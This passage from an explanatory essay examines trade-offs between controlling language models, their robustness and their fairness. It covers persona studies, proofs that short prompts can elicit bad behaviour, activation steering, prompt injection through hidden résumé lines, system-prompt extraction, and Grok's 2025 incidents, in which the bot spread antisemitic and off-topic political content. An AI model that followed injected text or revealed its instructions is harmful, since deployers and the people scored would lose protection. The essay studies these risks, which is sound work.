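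Some of the rewrites changed a fact. Two other models checked a sample and flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites as materially different. GPT-4o mini's decisions differed in 5.0% of all pairs in that sample and in 4.7% of the pairs that neither model had flagged, so altered facts probably explain little of the instability.

Priest then rewrote every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This reduced GPT-4o mini's education gap by 94% and its social status gap by 87%, but did not clearly improve stability. In Jev, a system that gives a probability for each remedy, the rewriting reversed two of the gaps. Taking a majority vote over three standard styles reduced GPT-4o mini's conflicting decisions only from 4.1% to 3.6%. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) reports better results from neutral rewriting and from majority votes over repeated answers, which improved both stability and equality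 between groups. Rewriting and voting evidently need testing in each system.

All three of Priest's systems reacted at least 49 times as strongly to relevant facts as to the writer's style, so they did not look fair just because they ignored the complaints. But Priest did not vary the operator's instructions, and a model that responds to facts may still fail to follow them.

Whether a persona should account for much of the variation in a model's output depends on whether anyone asked for the persona to have an effect. *Stable Personas* (2026) attributes about 90% of the variation in models' scores to the persona they were told to adopt and less than 1% to the wording of the prompt, as should happen under good control. In Priest's study, the complainant's apparent background explained about 1.6% of the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money for the same complaint, when ideally it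 would have explained none.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) examines whether following a persona conflicts with doing a task well. It found that seven models followed other instructions less well when they had a persona. As conversations grew longer, their answers became more like those of a model without one.

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) show in *PerMix-RLVR* that at least one such conflict depends on training. They measured a model's accuracy on mathematics problems under different personas, which should not affect the answers. They also measured how consistently the model stayed in character when playing a role.

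| Training | Accuracy, worst persona | Accuracy, best persona | Role-playing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.6% | 46.0% | 3.19 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 34.0% | 49.6% | 3.06 |
| The same rewards, with personas in the prompts | 41.0% | 48.6% | 3.41 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model more accurate and somewhat steadier but worse at playing a role. When Oh and colleagues added varied personas to the training problems, the model became much steadier and better at playing a role. They did not measure differences between groups.

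Controllability can depend on wording that should not matter. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 models to judge requests as safe or unsafe under policies that differed from the usual ones. On one set of prompts in four languages, the new policies required the models to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%. When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with the numbers 1 and 2 and kept the definitions the same, the models followed the new policies more than twice as well.

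## Arguments that a trade-off is unavoidable, and how it is framed

Experiments cover only the models and training methods people have tried. In some, control improved along with another property, as when Oh and colleagues added varied personas to mathematics problems during training. A proof that no model can avoid a trade-off would outweigh such results, provided its definitions matched the properties people care about. That match is hard to achieve. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, notes that definitions of robustness and fairness for these models can be ambiguous and lack a simple mathematical form.

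### The alignment trilemma

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim. It argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, cannot represent diverse human values, be robust and stay computationally practical all at once. In the paper's opening example, raters in San Francisco find a direct answer helpful, while raters in Tokyo find it harmful because it breaks norms of politeness. Using both groups' ratings makes the reward model noisier. The developer then restrains training to limit the effect of the noise, which pulls the language model back towards the majority's preferences.

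They call a trained model a policy, *π*, and write *V*ₕ(*π*) for the value that a person *h* places on it. A policy is *ε*-representative if

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_h[V_h(\pi)] - \hat V(\pi)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The first term is the average value over the whole population, and the second is the reward model's estimate. A procedure is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A policy is *δ*-robust if its average value under a randomly chosen disturbance is at least a minimum *V*ₘᵢₙ with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Disturbances include hostile inputs, corrupted training data and changes over time.

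This kind of representativeness depends on how accurately an average is estimated, so a policy can be representative while ignoring minorities. If 95% of people value a policy at 0.9 and 5% value it at 0.1, the average is 0.86, and an estimate of 0.86 makes the policy perfectly representative. A policy that everyone values at 0.1 is also perfectly representative if the estimate is 0.1. The definition of robustness also averages over people, so an attack that harms only a small group may not count.

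The three definitions also do not conflict by themselves. Suppose an assistant gives every résumé a score of 50, people value this assistant at 0.5 on average, and *V*ₘᵢₙ is 0.5. The assistant is then robust, and a modest survey is enough to estimate its value. The trilemma therefore holds only if *V*ₘᵢₙ is higher than any useless policy can reach, and Sahoo and colleagues do not specify such a threshold.

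The three terms do not include controllability. The definitions assess one policy for everyone, without an operator who could instruct it differently in San Francisco and Tokyo. A steerable model could be direct in one city and more polite in the other, which would ease the disagreement in the opening example. Sahoo and colleagues propose something similar, with regional modules that share a safety module.

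Their central mathematical claim is that achieving both representativeness and robustness takes a number of operations at least proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa\,2^{d}}{\varepsilon^{2}\,n\,\delta}$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions of the context and *n* appears to be the size of the population. The paper does not define *κ* and gives no proof of the bound. Each extra dimension doubles the bound. With *κ* = 1, *d* = 50, a million people, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.001, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ operations, the low end of the range the paper mentions. If an operation is one arithmetic step, a modern AI chip could do this in under a minute. The high end, 10⁵¹, would be infeasible. Replacing the million people with 8 billion makes the bound 8,000 times lower, although the paper argues that large populations make the problem harder.

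Exponential growth would be plausible if developers had to treat every combination of *d* yes-or-no features as a separate case. But a model that has learned to disregard age does not have to relearn this for every job, city and language. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the difficulty, and that current systems can improve a lot before reaching any theoretical limit.

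### How many people a developer would have to ask

The same paper estimates that global representation requires 10⁷ to 10⁸ samples, while developers collect only 10³ to 10⁴. It does not derive the larger figure. A standard inequality for averages, which Gaikwad (2025) uses in a one-sided form in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, provides a comparison. Suppose a developer fixes one policy in advance and asks *m* randomly chosen people to value it between 0 and 1. The probability that their average is wrong by more than *ε* is at most 2exp(−2*mε*²). To keep this probability below *q*, the developer needs

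$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/q)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.001, this is ln(2000) / 0.0002, or about 38,000 people. The formula does not depend on population size, so the same sample size would be enough for a city or the whole world.

With only 1,000 people, the error would still be at most about 0.06 at the same confidence level. Sahoo and colleagues put the error of current systems at about 0.3 with roughly that many raters. A random sample would hardly ever have so large an error by chance, so most of it would have to come from who the raters are. The paper describes them as mainly Western, educated and relatively rich. Recruiting different people would reduce that error without requiring exponentially more computation.

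Training needs more data than this because it searches through many policies instead of evaluating one chosen in advance, and it favours those with high estimates, some of which are high only by luck. To keep the estimates for *M* policies accurate at the same time, the developer can replace ln(2/*q*) with ln(2*M*/*q*). A million policies would require about 107,000 people. A neural network can express far more policies than that, and the raters compare answers instead of valuing whole policies, so the requirement could be much higher. The figure of 10⁷ to 10⁸ may therefore be right for some training methods, but this depends on details the paper does not give.

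A stricter definition of representativeness leads to a similar figure. If the estimate has to be accurate to 0.01 for each of 200 groups, with the same overall failure probability, it requires about 64,500 people per group, or 12.9 million in total. This total is large, but it grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups, not exponentially. Even with accurate estimates of what each group thinks of a policy, no one would be obliged to serve the smaller groups well.

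### When aims disagree

Gaikwad proves a more modest result about three aims. Suppose that in a share *s* of cases each aim has a different best action, and that each aim loses at least *c* under another aim's best action. The three losses then add up to at least *sc*. If the aims disagree in 2% of cases and *c* is 0.5, the total loss is at least 0.01, so at least one aim loses 0.0033 or more.

The size of the trade-off therefore depends on how often the aims conflict. If an employer asks for equal treatment and no applicant hides instructions in a résumé, one set of scores can satisfy everyone. The proof also compares only the three best actions, so it leaves out compromises that are nearly as good for every aim and could make the loss smaller.

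Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), whose *EvalSafetyGap* reviews 373 studies of evaluation and safety, use the term "alignment trilemma" for a different set of aims: whether a method improves its target score, whether that score represents the real goal, and whether the improvement lasts under attacks and in new conditions. They present these aims as an engineering checklist and explicitly not as an impossibility result, since a method can improve on all three in a given setting. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes another trilemma, in which one option is to limit what AI systems can do so that people can still verify their safety. Evidence for one of these trilemmas does not automatically support the others.

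### Rare behaviours that a prompt can bring out

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) provide actual proofs in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, and their subject is prompts. They describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

*P*₋ is a badly behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the initial weight of the bad component. A prompt changes the weights, just as Reddit-like sentences raised the probability of Reddit in the simplified example about Mancelle-3B. Each sentence of the model's output has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to 1 for very good, and the bad component's average never rises above some negative number *γ*. The main theorem guarantees that some prompt brings the whole model's average below *γ* + *η*, for any positive *η*, and that the prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

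$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\eta}+\ln 4\right)$$

The number *β* measures how different the two components remain as the text gets longer. In tests on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated *β* at 5 to 20 and ln(1/*α*) at 18 to 30. With *β* = 10, ln(1/*α*) = 25 and *η* = 0.1, the formula gives a length of 2.9 sentences. If further training made the bad component a million times rarer, the length would rise only to 4.3 sentences, because it depends on the logarithm of *α*.

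In this theory, a protective system prompt lengthens the prompt an attacker may need, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length, but does not make the attack impossible. In a test on Llama 2 13B chat, the default protective prompt delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence. Generating several answers and keeping the best also helps only a little. With 1,000 answers, it adds ln(1000)/*β* sentences to the prompt the attacker may need, or 0.7 sentences if *β* is 10.

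The theorem is narrower than the paper's summary, which refers to any behaviour with a non-zero probability. Language models normally give every possible sentence some tiny probability, so a theorem with no other condition would apply to every behaviour of every model. The bad component must also remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text is, and it must behave badly on average after every possible prompt. A component that insults people only until a system prompt forbids it does not meet the second condition. The theorem also assumes that the model's weights stay fixed, and it does not cover a separate program that blocks bad answers. Wolf and colleagues could not extract a model's true components, so they estimated the parameters from stand-ins.

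For controllability, the most important feature of the theory is that it treats a prompt as a single piece of text, with no rule that the employer's sentences count for more than an applicant's. Training like that of Guo and colleagues teaches a model to treat the two differently, and human attackers succeeded much less often after it. Some attacks still succeeded, which fits the view that training seldom removes a behaviour completely. But the theorem does not imply that a model must become easier to attack as it becomes more obedient to its operator.

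Wolf and colleagues offer a conjecture that comes closer to a trade-off. They estimated *β* to be five times higher for the chat model than for the version without assistant training. Such training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, and so easier to bring out. If, for illustration, it raised ln(1/*α*) from 5 to 25 and *β* from 4 to 20, the bad component would become almost 500 million times rarer, yet ln(1/*α*)/*β* would stay at 1.25 sentences. The experiments covered two behaviours in models that are now old.

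### What stronger steering costs

Activation steering falls outside that theorem because it changes the model's internal states while the model is running. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) analysed it in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They measure helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the steering. In simplified notation, their two bounds are

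$$B(r) \ge \tanh\!\big(ar + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big)$$

$$H(r) \le \frac{H_0}{H_0+(1-H_0)\,c\,(1+b^2r^2/2)}$$

*B* is the behaviour score from −1 to 1, *H* is helpfulness, and *r* is the strength of the steering vector. *B*₀ and *H*₀ are the values without steering. *a* and *b* measure how strongly the vector affects the intended behaviour and other answers, respectively, and *c* reflects how tight the second bound is. At low strength, the guaranteed behaviour improves roughly in proportion to *r*, while the limit on helpfulness falls by an amount roughly proportional to *r*². Doubling the strength would then double the gain and quadruple the loss, which is why Wolf and colleagues recommend moderate steering.

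The table gives the bounds for a model that starts with a behaviour score of −0.5 and 80% helpfulness. It uses *a* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0.5, which are consistent with the estimates in the paper.

| Strength | Behaviour score, at least | Helpfulness, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 88.9% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 87.7% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 84.2% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 66.0% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 37.2% |

The upper limit on helpfulness starts at 88.9%, above the true value of 80%, and drops below 80% only at a strength of about 2.8. By then, the behaviour score is at least 0.98. The theorem therefore proves that strong steering reduces helpfulness in this example, but does not show whether moderate steering does. In experiments on two versions of Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the tested behaviours, and accuracy on knowledge questions fell only moderately.

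Both bounds require the change in the model's final layer to grow in proportion to the strength of the vector. For the behaviour that the developer wants to change, the vector must also separate good answers from bad ones by a clear margin. That is doubtful for disguised attacks, since Goyal and Daumé found that disguised dangerous requests produced internal states close to those of harmless ones. For unrelated questions, the vector must act like random noise on the most likely answers. Even then, the limit on helpfulness holds only with a certain probability, which is 80% if the noise affects ten likely answers.

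Wolf and colleagues point out that further training does not necessarily add such noise. Prompts do not add a fixed vector either, and Braun and colleagues found that prompts hardly affected the quality of summaries. The proven cost therefore applies to one method of steering, not to controllability in general.

### Fairness criteria that conflict without any steering

Part of the difficulty exists before anyone steers a model. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. As Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the two findings are compatible because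 of this equation:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

The base rate *p* is the share of a group that reoffends. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it does not. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.

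In the data Chouldechova used, the base rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that in each group, 60% of the tool's high-risk ratings are correct and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders. For 1,000 people in each group, the results would be as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 306 | 234 |
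| People who do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 204 | 156 |
| False positive rate | 41.6% | 25.6% |

Equalizing false positive rates would require accepting less reliable ratings for one group or missing a different share of reoffenders in each group.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about three conditions on risk scores. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The two groups must also have the same average score among people who reoffend, and the same average score among people who do not.

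These three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. Let *x* be the average score of a group's members who reoffend and *y* that of those who do not. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. If two groups have different base rates but the same *x* and *y*, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives *x* − *y* = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every reoffender must score 1 and everyone else 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

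The result applies however the scores are produced, including by human judgement. An employer can prompt the résumé assistant to favour a particular criterion, but no prompt can make it satisfy all three when the theorem applies. Ignoring group membership does not help, because the scoring rule in the theorem never uses it. An assistant that gives identical résumés the same score whatever the name would pass the usual name-swapping test, but it could still reject suitable applicants from one group more often than those from another.

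But the theorem does not justify every unequal error rate. In the hate-speech test by Debevc and colleagues, half the texts about each group were hateful, so differences in base rates cannot explain why Gemma 3 27B missed far more of the hateful texts about women than of those about LGBTQ+ people. The theorem also assumes the recorded outcomes are correct. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as future arrest, and arrest rates depend on policing as well as on crime. Many requests to a language model, such as to speak as a trade-union representative, have no recorded outcome.

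### What each framing assumes and hides

None of these proofs establishes a general conflict between controllability, robustness and fairness, but the way people frame the problem can make one seem obvious. Plotting one score against another encourages people to look for a frontier. This is useful to a buyer choosing between existing models if the scores measure what the buyer cares about, but it can hide why the trade-off exists and whom it harms. For instance, the conflict that Hermon and colleagues found between security and fidelity might not have appeared on a chart of security against general ability.

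Framing the problem as a trilemma leads people to ask which of three goals to give up. That question makes sense only if the goals are incompatible in the range that matters, and it draws attention away from how often they conflict and by how much. The framing can also serve as an excuse. Sahoo and colleagues warn that developers could cite computational limits to justify biased systems.

People who look for side effects start from a requested change and check what else changed. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a reason why some side effects of activation steering may be unavoidable. A space with *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more independent concepts than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. For example, three directions in a plane can be at most 60 degrees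 apart, and at that spacing, moving one unit along any of them also moves half a unit along each of the others.

This overlap doesn't have to be large in a real model. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1.6%. A bigger weakness of the framing is that it assumes the request is acceptable. If an employer asks for lower scores for older applicants and the assistant changes only those scores, there are no side effects. An applicant's hidden line could also raise that applicant's score without side effects.

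The dilemma between safety and security that Hoscilowicz describes does take account of who is steering, since it assumes that the same capacity serves developers and attackers. For example, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that the geometry of a model's internal states can predict whether steering will work. This could help developers correct unwanted behaviour, but also help attackers find the behaviours that are easiest to manipulate. The danger is clearest when an attacker can edit the model's internals. When the attacker can only write text, framing the problem as a dilemma can lead readers to overlook the possibility of training a model to respond differently to different sources.

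The same measurement can be described as a strength or a weakness. Miehling and colleagues treat steerability as a strength, while *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* interprets a larger shift in a model's answers as "greater susceptibility to prompt-based manipulation". The size of the shift does not show whether anyone manipulated the model, because that depends on who wrote the prompt and whether they were entitled to steer the model on that subject.

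Ranking sources by authority settles that question in advance, which makes it the most useful framing for deciding what a model should do when instructions conflict. It assumes that the model can tell who wrote what and that the highest-ranked sources deserve their position. Ulurmak and Kurban list the instruction hierarchy among defences against attempts to make models break their rules, and note that it does not cover every kind. The ranking also does not make the winning instruction fair, so an assistant can follow the ranking perfectly and still apply an employer's bias to every résumé.

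## How companies and governments divide the right to steer

An instruction hierarchy determines which instruction a model follows when instructions conflict, but someone has to decide beforehand what each party may ask for. Providers set these limits in public documents about how their models should behave, and governments set them through purchasing rules and product law. These rules affect whether the employer with the résumé assistant may ask for younger applicants, whether outsiders can find out if it does, and who is responsible for the result.

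### Fixed rules and defaults at OpenAI

OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models now need good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new edition groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

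Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection. Each rule's level of authority determines who can change it. The table follows the October 2025 edition, whose ranking still applies.

| Level | Who writes the rules | Who can override them |
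|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | No one |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | The deployer, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; the deployer can replace the defaults |
| User | The user, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI and the deployer; the user can replace the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults | Deployers and users, even by implication |

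Only an explicit instruction can replace a user-level default, but context alone can replace a guideline. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

This scheme gives deployers wide latitude. OpenAI expects deployers that restrict their users too much to lose customers in an open market. Competition may protect a student who can switch to another mathematics tutor, but it does little for job applicants, who are not the employer's customers and did not choose its software.

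OpenAI also promises users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, access to trustworthy safety-critical information and an account of the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It promises them that personalisation will not override anything above the guideline level. It encourages businesses that build on its models to make the same commitments but does not require it. A recruiter using her employer's AI assistant may therefore know less about its rules than she would about ChatGPT's.

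The new edition covers vague instructions in more detail. Mowshowitz quotes a passage on the tension between two failures: following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in the cases nobody foresaw, and privately deciding what people "really" want, which replaces their judgement with the model's. A model may point out something a user has overlooked, such as that they will probably regret an angry email, but it should not act as if the user has already made the choice it predicts. The same applies to instructions from deployers and from OpenAI itself.

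If the employer asks for candidates who will stay with the company for decades, a model could guess that this means young people and lower the scores of everyone over 50. Under the new guidance, it should point out the ambiguity instead. The change matters for fairness as well as control, because a model that looks for the intention behind a prompt has more chances to read a prejudice into it.

### Discrimination and political perspective

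OpenAI's highest-level commitments, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, rule out using its models for persecution or for "targeted or scaled exclusion". This wording seems aimed more at abuses of power than at ordinary unfair hiring. The root level is more relevant to the employer, because the new edition puts more emphasis there on not breaking applicable laws. If age discrimination is illegal where the employer operates, the model should not follow the employer's instruction to favour the young, even though it outranks the recruiter's. The emphasis on law should not prevent the model from helping the synagogue that may lawfully look for a Reform Jewish director.

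To apply that rule, the model needs accurate information about the law and the facts. The instruction "Prefer recent graduates" doesn't mention age, and whether it is lawful can depend on the country and the reason for the preference. A rule about instructions also can't prevent bias that nobody asked for, such as the racial gaps that Karvonen and Marks found in hiring decisions.

Under the Spec, the model should approach political questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not infer such a preference from what it thinks they want to hear. A newspaper could therefore set up an assistant to argue from a conservative position, but a system prompt that only mentions a conservative reader should not have that effect. The prompts Neumann and colleagues used are a borderline case because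 they named the user's identity and also asked for answers true to it.

Under the rule for deployers, users may not know that the deployer chose a perspective, because they may not see the system prompt. A user who mistakes the conservative assistant's answers for the model's neutral view has not chosen that perspective, even though the deployer was entitled to choose it.

The rules in the Spec are also statements of intent, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as Constantin notes. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between what developers promise and how their models behave, citing an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in the Spec's new edition have answers that several rules would support anyway. Such examples don't show a model or a reader what to do when rules conflict,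 which is when a deployer would most need to know who prevails.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic describes how it intends its Claude models to behave in a document it calls a constitution, and it published a new version in January 2026. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

The constitution compares an operator, its word for a deployer, to an employer whom a new employee trusts within limits. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even if the operator doesn't state the reason. The more harmful the instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Operators can restrict what users may change, or give users as much latitude as operators have.

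Some protections for users apply regardless of the operator's instructions. Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should not deceive users in ways that damage their interests. It should also refuse to take part in clearly illegal acts against them, which, under the constitution, include discrimination based on protected characteristics.

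That last protection covers users, but the people the résumé assistant could harm are applicants. Under the constitution, Claude should protect people outside the conversation mainly by using its judgement to weigh possible harms to them and consider values such as equal treatment. The constitution's short list of absolute prohibitions covers extreme cases, such as weapons capable of mass casualties, but not ordinary discrimination. An applicant's protection therefore depends on how well Claude recognises discriminatory instructions and how heavily it weighs the harm.

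Anthropic's default on politics resembles OpenAI's. Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally avoid giving opinions on divisive issues. An operator can change this, for example by having Claude provide one-sided arguments for debate practice. Both companies thus let authorized parties override political neutrality, but they don't let anyone authorize some kinds of harm.

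### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which addresses political bias by setting two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first is truthfulness in answers to factual questions. The second is ideological neutrality, which forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the end user prompts those judgements or can readily access them.

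The exception separates steering by the user from bias built in by the vendor, based on who asked for the judgement and whether the reader could know about it. A model can give a civil servant the strongest case against a tax if asked for it. But the vendor breaks the rule if it has secretly trained or instructed the model to oppose the tax whenever the subject comes up, even though the civil servant could receive identical text.

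Read literally, the second half of the exception also allows a slant that the vendor discloses. The order lets vendors demonstrate transparency by sharing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and it discourages agencies from demanding model weights. The exception is less clear when someone between the vendor and the user does the steering. For example, an agency's contractor might write a slanted system prompt for a neutral model. The civil servant using the model did not prompt that slant, so the exception would apply only if the system prompt were readily accessible to them.

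The word "intentionally" also limits the neutrality principle. Nobody has shown that a developer intended the racial disparities that Karvonen and Marks measured, so the principle would hardly apply to them, however large they are. The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideological dogma. A vendor might reasonably wonder whether a system prompt calling for equal treatment of all groups would count as neutral, or whether that depends on how the prompt defines equality.

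In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that directs agencies' spending and procurement, issued guidance on applying the order in contracts. It told agencies to obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, which summarises how a model works and its limits. Agencies also need a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and can ask vendors for more detailed information if needed. The guidance applies only to federal purchases, so a private employer can buy a model that fails both principles, subject to other laws.

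### Duties that follow the system's purpose in the European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to what a system is for and what each company does with it. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates falls into its high-risk category. The duties for such uses are now due to apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as machinery or medical devices, from August 2028. European employment law already prohibits discrimination, so employers can be liable for it before those dates.

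Three of the coming duties match properties discussed so far. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. They must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. Their systems must also withstand errors and attempts by unauthorised people to alter their outputs, and the hidden line in a résumé would be such an attempt.

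A system prompt does not fit easily under the first duty, because it is not training or test data. An employer could add the sentence "You are a blunt, experienced recruiter" and women's scores could fall even if the data had no flaws. The provider's broader duty to identify and manage risks to fundamental rights fits better, if the provider could foresee such a prompt.

Who has those duties depends on how the employer got its hiring system. Suppose the employer rents a general-purpose assistant and writes instructions that make it score résumés. If a company changes a system's intended purpose and the change makes the system high-risk, the Act treats that company as the provider of the resulting system. The employer would then take over the provider's duties, including those on data, accuracy and robustness. The original provider would have to help with information and technical access,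 unless it had clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

If the employer instead buys a finished hiring product, the vendor is the provider and the employer is a deployer. The employer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell applicants that it is using the system. It must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the employer asks for "a young team" in the product's free-text box, it breaks discrimination law and probably the vendor's instructions, but it becomes a provider only if the request amounts to a substantial modification or a change of purpose. The Act's definitions of those terms do not mention prompts, so courts and regulators may have to decide when a prompt counts as a substantial modification.

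The vendor may share the blame, because a product that accepts any instruction about applicants is easier to misuse than one that rejects instructions mentioning age. But a vendor that locks every setting prevents employers from correcting a bias that appears only among their own applicants. Responsibility under the Act is easiest to assign when one company controls both the instructions and the testing, which is seldom true when a prompt has several authors.

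### Two changes to Grok

Twice in 2025, instructions given to Grok, a widely used model, changed how it treated groups of people. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and answers people publicly on the social network X. In May it began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball.

In its statement, xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt in the early hours of 14 May. The company said the change had bypassed the usual review and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against internal policies. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It also promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and to have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

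No instruction hierarchy would have stopped that change, because the new text was in the system prompt, which xAI normally uses to steer the bot. A model better trained to follow its system prompt would have complied more consistently. Preventing this kind of steering requires controls on who can edit the prompt.

The July failure had a different cause. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. A few days later, xAI apologised and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. For about 16 hours, that code had given Grok old instructions to be blunt, not to worry about offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said this made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones.

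xAI listed no instruction to be hostile to Jews. But the instruction to reflect a post's tone gave strangers influence over the bot, since anyone could write an extremist post and ask Grok to respond. The deployer's request for a more human style looked legitimate, but it weakened both robustness to hostile text and equal treatment. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experiment, then removed the old code and published the bot's new system prompt. Its statement did not include measurements from those experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed or whether another model would have reacted the same way.

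### Publishing or auditing system prompts

The Grok incidents are a good argument for disclosing prompts. If the May prompt had been public as soon as it changed, readers could have seen why Grok answered a question about baseball by bringing up South Africa. Disclosure also helps in less dramatic cases, because users who can read that a deployer has asked for a conservative perspective can allow for it. Publishing a prompt is a much smaller step than giving outsiders access to a model's weights, and a journalist or a works council can read it because it is in ordinary language.

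Companies have already published some of this material. Anthropic releases the system prompts of its own Claude apps, and OpenAI promises users of its consumer products further transparency when it significantly adapts the model's behaviour, for example through system messages. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public framework and argues against concentrating control of AI "in the hands of a few". But neither company's general rules include the instructions an employer gives its hiring assistant, which belong to the employer as the deployer.

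Deployers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A prompt may contain months of work that a competitor could quickly copy, or details of suppliers, prices or unreleased products. A published list of scoring criteria would let applicants tailor their résumés to it, honestly or not. Attackers who know a system's instructions can also test their text against a copy of it. Secrecy gives limited protection against attackers, however, because a determined user can often get a model to reveal its prompt, so a deployer that relies on secrecy for protection should probably assume that the prompt will become known.

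Reading a prompt is also an unreliable way to judge its effects. No one could have predicted from the wording of Feng and colleagues' personas which gaps between groups would widen. An auditor of the résumé assistant would have to run the actual prompt on matched résumés, but could do so under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. The employer would need to repeat the test whenever it reworded the prompt or the provider replaced the model.

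Someone who audits a prompt also has to know that the system is really using it, and what other text software adds before the input reaches the model. xAI committed in May to publishing Grok's prompts, yet it traced the July failure to instructions supplied by upstream code. A deployer could keep a dated log of the complete input for each decision. If an applicant complained, an investigator could then check the exact instructions behind the applicant's score without the employer having to publish them.

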